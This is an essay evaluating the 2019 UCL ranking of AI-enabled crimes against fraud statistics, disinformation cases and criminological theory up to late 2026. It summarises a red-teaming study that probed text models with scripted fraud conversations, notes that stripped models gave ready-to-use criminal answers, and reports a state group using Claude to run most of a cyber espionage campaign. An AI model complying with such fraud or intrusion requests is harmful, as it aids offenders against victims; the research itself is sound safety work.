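The 2019 AI workshop also began with a search for examples, but it mixed academic papers with news and fiction, and readers can't tell from its scores which crimes anyone had shown to be possible. A systematic review separates demonstrations from guesses. It also shows how little evidence there is, which is easy to miss in a ranking, because a list of twenty crimes looks equally complete whether it rests on hundreds of experiments or none. But a review covers only crimes that someone has written about, and it doesn't show which crimes matter most.

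In 2022, the same team followed the review with a study that used the Delphi technique, in which experts propose scenarios and rate them over several rounds. Between rounds, they usually see a summary of the group's answers and can change their own. Researchers can then see whether a disagreement persists after the experts have considered the other answers, which they can't learn from a single workshop that records one joint score per group. Even if the experts agree after several rounds, they may all be wrong.

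The metaverse study by Gómez-Quintero and colleagues used two panels of experts. Both rated sexual crimes, such as those involving child abuse material, and crimes against the person, such as hate crime, among the greatest future risks and the hardest to address. The UCL ranking barely covers such crimes, and its closest entry is AI-assisted stalking, on the second-lowest level. The metaverse study also considered whether ideas about managing physical places could help in virtual ones. For example, the company running a virtual world might have a role similar to that of a pub landlord, who can throw out a violent customer.

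### Johnson on AI and policing

In his 2024 *Security Journal* article, Johnson treats AI as part of a wider change in crime. He writes that traditional offences have been falling for some time in most countries, while new technologies and the ways people use them create new opportunities for offenders. His examples include crimes involving AI, online fraud and crime in the metaverse.

Johnson and Kate Bowers go into more detail in "Facing the Future of Crime". They find the pace of change in generative AI "quite startling" and expect offenders to find ways around the safeguards on chatbots. They list five potential crimes: impersonation for fraud, including fake kidnappings; driverless cars used as weapons; large-scale phishing; AI-written fake news; and blackmail using content that AI has gathered. These are five of the six crimes of high concern in the UCL ranking; the sixth is the disruption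 of AI-controlled systems. The workshop's priorities therefore seem to have shaped how Johnson describes the threat.

Bowers and Johnson welcome the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but say that such action should ideally have come almost half a decade earlier, which would have been around the time of the workshop. Their article is about crime and what the police should do about it, and they mention only in passing that technological change may pose existential threats.

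They also want the police to adopt new technology, and think that British forces have historically been ill prepared for it. But it is hard to know what to buy. The College of Policing already rates crime prevention measures on whether they work, how they work, where they work, how to implement them and what they cost. There is reliable evidence that body-worn cameras reduce complaints against the police, but the evidence that they reduce crime is unreliable, and there is little or none on how they work or whether they are worth the money. Many officers already wear these cameras, so the evidence will be even patchier for a tool that came out last year.

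Bowers and Johnson therefore propose a longer checklist of nine headings, called CRIMEFACE. Its additions include how the public will react to a tool, whether it could be misused or backfire, how soon it will become obsolete, and whether its use is ethical. They admit that hard data on these points will rarely exist and suggest using expert panels, public surveys and focus groups instead. The checklist is a sensible list of questions to ask before signing a contract, but it includes no method for weighing the answers, for instance when a tool reduces crime but the public distrusts it.

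### How crime opportunities change

Johnson's most recent contribution is more theoretical. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, October 2026), with Johnson as last author, sets out four ways in which new crime opportunities arise. Its structure comes from biology, where a population may split into separate species because of a physical barrier, for example, or while still sharing a habitat. In crime, the modus operandi, or method of committing the crime, evolves instead of the species. Methods can spread much faster than genes because offenders copy each other.

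| Mechanism | How the opportunity changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space-driven | Places differ, so different methods succeed in them | Burglars reach some riverside homes in Florida by boat, while those in British suburbs climb on wheelie bins |
| Utility-motivated | The setting stays the same, but offenders find an easier, safer or more rewarding method | Phishers added fake websites to mass emails, and later wrote messages for individual victims |
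| Pressure-driven | Prevention, a new law or a sudden shock closes off the old method | Chip and PIN pushed card fraudsters towards online purchases, which need no PIN |
| Attraction-led | Offenders choose to move into a neighbouring setting | Drug dealers moved from meeting buyers in person to online markets |

Car theft shows how one mechanism can follow another. Electronic immobilisers stopped thieves from starting a car without its key, so some began stealing keys from houses, using a long pole with a hook or magnet pushed through the letterbox. This change was pressure-driven. Manufacturers then introduced keyless entry, which unlocks the car when it detects the owner's key fob nearby. Thieves responded with the relay attack, in which electronic devices relay the fob's signal to the car so that it unlocks and starts without the thief having to take the fob. Hammocks and colleagues classify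 this second change as utility-motivated, because a new tool made the same crime easier in the same setting.

The offence was car theft throughout, which leads to the paper's boldest claim, that completely new types of crime very rarely appear. Usually the method changes instead. The UCL ranking fits this fairly well, because fraud, blackmail, burglary, stalking and forgery are all much older than AI. The practical advice for horizon scanning is to look for new methods of committing familiar offences instead of trying to imagine new ones.

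But the claim depends a good deal on how the paper defines crime. Hammocks and colleagues define it by law, and legislators usually have to know about a harmful act before they can ban it. A truly new kind of harm therefore doesn't count as a crime until it is no longer new. They give the example of using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, which they describe as a form of offending "yet to be criminalised". They also accept that other definitions may suit longer time horizons better.

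The theory is more useful for thinking about displacement, which it classes as one kind of pressure-driven change. According to the paper, pressure can also make a form of crime die out. Each mechanism requires watching for different things. Before introducing a new security measure, for example, the police might ask which methods it will push offenders towards. For utility-motivated changes, they would look out for new tools that make an existing crime easier.

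The boundaries between the mechanisms are not very firm. In a "wrench attack", one of the paper's examples, robbers use or threaten violence to make someone hand over cryptocurrency. The paper calls this attraction-led, a voluntary move from online theft to physical robbery. Yet it also says the robbers are getting around strong digital security, which sounds more like pressure. Two analysts could easily put the same crime in different categories and would then recommend different responses.

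Another difficulty is the rule that a new method matters only if it lasts. The rule keeps one-off oddities out of the analysis, but an analyst looking for early warnings can't know which methods will last. A crime harvest may also end within a few years and still leave many victims.

SUPA is a classification illustrated with historical cases that were chosen because they fit. The cases show that the four categories can describe past changes, but they don't show how common each kind of change is, or whether knowing the categories would have helped anyone predict relay attacks. The authors leave measurement to future work, which would require software that can extract criminal methods from the free text of police reports. Even that software would detect only methods that offenders had already used.

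## How the ranking compares with events up to December 2026

UCL announced the ranking on 4 August 2020, eighteen months after the workshop. In the press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*, Johnson spoke about preparing for a world that keeps creating new opportunities, "good and bad". Journalists were more interested in the top-ranked crime. The Independent's headline, *Deepfakes are the most dangerous crime of the future, researchers say*, left out AI and so turned a comparison of twenty uses of AI into a claim about all future crime. The article also merged two of the press release's examples, discrediting politicians and posing as someone's child, into one about discrediting a public figure by impersonating a relative.

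Input, a technology site, told its readers to expect "genuine chaos in the near future" unless someone prevented these problems. Verdict, a business technology site, credited the ranking to "criminal scientists". Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime* was the most accurate headline, since the workshop had produced a list of possibilities. UCL's own headline probably encouraged the others. Its phrase "most serious threat" sounds like a measurement, but the delegates had only sorted crimes relative to one another.

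Nobody can score the ranking as a forecast, because the delegates gave no probabilities and the 15-year period they considered runs until about 2034. None of the four ratings measured frequency, so a high rank did not mean that a crime would be common. A reader can still compare how much trouble the crimes near the top and bottom have caused so far, but only roughly, because police forces mostly record what an offender did rather than which software they used.

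### Impersonation

The delegates' first choice, audio and video impersonation, looks good. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes. The delegates had expected institutions to be harder to cheat than individuals, but the method worked against Arup.

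Official statistics came later. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes scammers using AI to make voice clones, identity documents, and videos of public figures or the victim's loved ones. The fake videos of loved ones closely resemble the family fraud that the delegates imagined.

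About $632 million of the $893 million came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the total is not a figure for deepfakes. The FBI identifies AI-related complaints from victims' statements and keywords, according to a comment to The Register that Shadow AI Watch quotes. This method misses victims who never noticed the AI. It may also count people who bought into a bogus "AI trading" scheme that contained no AI, which in the UCL ranking would be snake oil, a crime of medium concern.

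Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) gives a higher share. In its survey of 5,173 American adults, 12% of the scams that respondents described from 2025 involved AI or a deepfake. Gallup estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to scams that year. If the same share applied to them, about 1.8 million people would have lost money to scams involving AI. Only 13% of the scams reached the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, so official complaints could easily miss most of these cases. But the 12% is also based on what victims believed, and people who lost money to a convincing caller may prefer to think that the voice was AI-generated.

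The largest estimate of losses from AI-enabled fraud is the Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online scams and crimes is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation therefore seems to have scaled up the FBI's count to allow for unreported crime. If so, the $6.3 billion depends on the same keywords as the FBI's figure and is not independent evidence.

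The University of Amsterdam (2020) described an experiment in which researchers showed 287 people a deepfake of a Dutch politician making controversial remarks. Most found it credible and did not suspect manipulation, although the clip was short and its quality was "not optimal". Fakes have since improved, so the delegates were probably right that viewers could not be relied on to spot them.

Impersonation does not need AI, however. The FBI received more than 80,000 complaints in 2025 about callers posing as technical support staff or government officials, with losses of over $2.9 billion. That is more than three times the AI-related total, and much of this fraud comes from call centres staffed by people. Complaints about government impersonation alone rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025. Cloned voices may have contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't measure how much.

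### Phishing and fake news

The record on tailored phishing, ranked one level lower, is harder to interpret. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. This fall doesn't refute the delegates, because they expected messages to become more convincing, not necessarily more numerous. Business email compromise is a better test. In this crime, a fraudster poses as a supplier, colleague or lawyer to divert a payment, so the messages have to suit the victim. Complaints rose by about 16% in 2025, to 24,768, and losses by 10%, to $3.05 billion. These increases are smaller than one would expect if AI had made skilled phishing almost free.

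Researchers have shown that phishing with AI works. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers, and another in which a researcher used AI to write phishing messages addressed to more than 600 members of parliament. The second is almost exactly the automation the workshop had in mind. Neither experiment measures how many criminals work this way, and the 11% would be easier to interpret alongside the success rate of human-written emails sent to the same volunteers.

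AI-written disinformation has happened, with mixed results. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older tactics. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported this in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know its purpose. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention.

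In 2019 the delegates worried about the volume of fake news that AI could produce. The Iranian operators' comments were the easiest part of their campaign to mass-produce, but they seem to have achieved little. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, and an undetected campaign may be doing better. Still, producing a lot of text does not by itself attract readers. Political fakes also don't require AI. The Independent's article mentions a doctored interview with Keir Starmer and a video altered to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk, both made with ordinary editing.

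### Blackmail, sabotage and driverless cars

Blackmail has grown, but mostly not through the method the workshop described, in which software searches people's emails and browsing histories for secrets. The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, up from 48,223 two years earlier, and more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The offender usually pretends to be someone of the victim's age who wants a relationship, obtains a picture, and then threatens to publish it. In some cases the offender only claims to have a picture. AI could help with the pretence, but the basic method doesn't require data mining.

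These cases also show a problem with the delegates' average harm rating for blackmail. Sextortion victims whose ages the FBI knew reported losing about $44 million, roughly 0.2% of all losses in that year's complaints. More than 11,000 of them were under 20, and that group lost only $1.3 million. The FBI says shame and fear keep victims from asking for help, and dollar totals leave out nearly all of that harm.

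There is much less evidence that criminals are disrupting AI-controlled systems. Researchers have shown for years that AI systems can be fooled or corrupted, but criminals who want to stop a hospital or a factory can more easily use ransomware, which works on ordinary computers and doesn't require them to understand the victim's AI. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, roughly 2,200 of them from sectors that the United States classes as critical infrastructure. The delegates had rated disrupting AI-controlled systems lower for achievability because it would take detailed knowledge of the target, and that reasoning seems to have been sound. It may become less so as companies hand more of their operations to AI.

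There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a driverless car as a weapon, although the crime shared second place in the ranking. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but companies own and monitor them, so an attacker would have to take control of one instead of buying it. Any terrorist who can drive can still use an ordinary van. The delegates' high rating for achievability now looks like a mistake, although the ranking covers another eight years and a single attack could change that assessment.

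### The lower ranks

Some lower-ranked crimes have developed further than that. The clearest example is learning-based cyber attacks, which the delegates put on level 4 because they were unsure whether anyone could carry them out. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

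This group probed many targets at once, as the workshop had described. They were state-backed spies rather than ordinary criminals, but crime techniques tend to spread once somebody has shown that they work. FBI figures don't yet show a dramatic increase. Ransomware complaints rose by 28% between 2023 and 2025, and the figures don't show how many attackers used AI. Even so, it is hard to defend ranking these attacks below driverless cars.

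Stalking, on the second-lowest level, may also deserve to be higher, because crimes that each target one person can add up quickly. Complaints to the FBI about harassment and stalking rose from 9,587 in 2023 to 11,672 in 2024 and 21,557 in 2025. These totals don't show that AI caused the increase, and more people may have learned where to complain.

The bottom of the list has held up better. Complaints about counterfeits and breaches of copyright, which cover far more than fake art and music, rose to 2,386 in 2025, with losses of $27 million. The delegates may have been thinking of the wrong kind of forgery, though, since forged documents such as payslips don't have to convince an auction house. Mai and colleagues mention that forged documents account for 30% of false applications for bank accounts, and the FBI's list of AI-made fakes includes identity papers.

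Burglar bots have not become much of a problem. Car thieves can already reach keys behind a front door with a hooked pole, which is cheaper than a robot.

### The missing category

The ranking's most serious error is that its twenty categories do not include AI-made sexual imagery of children or of non-consenting adults. Fake images of a real adult could be counted as audio/video impersonation, but the delegates' examples of that category were fraud, access to secure systems and political manipulation. Images of a child who does not exist do not fit the category at all, because they impersonate nobody.

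Pornography was already the main use of deepfakes when UCL published the ranking. The Independent's article on the ranking cited research from June 2020 which found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic and that nearly all of those depicted women. The delegates could not have read this research because it came out after the workshop, but a use that accounted for almost all deepfakes online in 2020 can hardly have been obscure in 2019.

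The problem has since grown sharply. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching may explain some of that increase, but not a 260-fold rise in one year. The charity counts only what its analysts find and confirm, so the true number is higher. In 2025, the FBI also passed more than 5,700 sextortion submissions involving minors to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That count includes both real and fake images, but the difference may not matter much to the victim, since a threat to send a convincing fake to everyone at school works just as well.

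A likely explanation for the omission is the workshop's preference for crimes that harm society at large over crimes that harm one person at a time. Electoral interference was in the news, and the sessions on fake content were about trust, politics and money. The law does not explain the omission, because the organisers had told delegates to include acts that were not yet illegal. The format made the gap harder to notice afterwards, because readers can see and object to a low rating, but the results contain no record of a crime that nobody wrote on a sticky note.

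The omission is also relevant to Johnson's later claim, with Hammocks and colleagues, that new types of crime are very rare. Sexual abuse imagery is an old crime with a new method of production. An analyst who had gone through familiar offences and asked what AI would change about each would therefore probably have found it.

### How much does AI help a criminal?

The best evidence against alarm comes from the study by Mai and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. Much of the evidence above comes from victims, who can't see the offender's screen, and the researchers note that incident reports rarely identify the AI model involved. They therefore tested the models directly. With advice from police and policy experts, they scripted conversations about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Each conversation had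 twelve prompts, which followed the crime from planning to avoiding detection and finding more victims.

The researchers ran 20,088 tests on fourteen text models and graded the answers from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use them. A grade of 1 meant a refusal or no response, and a grade of 2 meant generic information. Of the answers, 88.5% got one of those two grades, while 5.6% got a 4 or more, which meant they contained ready-to-use material. On a separate scale, 67.5% of answers were no better than what experts would expect from a web search.

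This is reassuring about the models as they were when tested, and it is a reason to doubt any claim that a chatbot turns a novice into an expert fraudster. But a criminal can keep asking or choose the most compliant model, so the average answer is an imperfect measure of the risk. Two of the fourteen were freely downloadable models with their safety training removed, and 22.5% of answers from such models were ready to use.

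The study covers text only. Mai and colleagues point out that much reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video, so their results provide little evidence about the top-ranked crime. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed fairly well with human experts. The comparison with web searches relied on expert judgement, since nobody in the study tried to plan the crimes with a search engine.

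A further limit matters more for the UCL ranking. The study tests whether a model gives criminals useful information, while the delegates were mostly worried about the work AI could do for them. A romance fraudster already knows how to flatter a lonely person, but he doesn't have time to flatter two hundred at once, in languages he doesn't speak. A model could do that for him without providing any information he couldn't have looked up. Mai and colleagues cite research making a similar point, that tests of what a model can do may misjudge the danger if they ignore costs and scale. A model could therefore score low for information and still greatly increase the amount of fraud. The FBI and Gallup figures suggest that the effect so far is real but moderate.

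### Does the crime need a machine?

In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) proposes a simpler way to judge which crimes are near. He asks whether a crime needs a physical machine beyond what current AI systems have and, if so, whether people outside armies and research laboratories can realistically get one. Crimes that consist entirely of handling information, such as fraud and cyber attacks, come first. Robbery, burglary and assault come later because they depend on progress in robotics. Campedelli is writing about AI agents that act on their own, but his questions also work for AI used as a tool.

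The first question, whether a crime needs a machine, matches events well when applied to the UCL ranking. Impersonation, phishing, blackmail and fake news need no machine, and all four are now happening in some form. Crimes using driverless cars or burglar bots do need one, and neither has yet become a problem. Applying the question would have moved learning-based cyber attacks up the ranking. AI-made sexual imagery would also have ranked higher, but it was not on the list.

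The second question means the test does not rule out violence altogether. Campedelli notes that armies already use autonomous weapons, and that criminals have obtained firearms and explosives from military stores before. By this reasoning, the black market matters more than new model releases when tracking the risk from attack drones and military robots.

Campedelli's test benefits from hindsight, since by 2025 it was clear that online fraud had come first. It also sorts crimes only by how soon they might occur. Fake reviews and fake kidnappings both easily pass the first question, so a police force deciding where to assign detectives would still need a way to judge which is worse.
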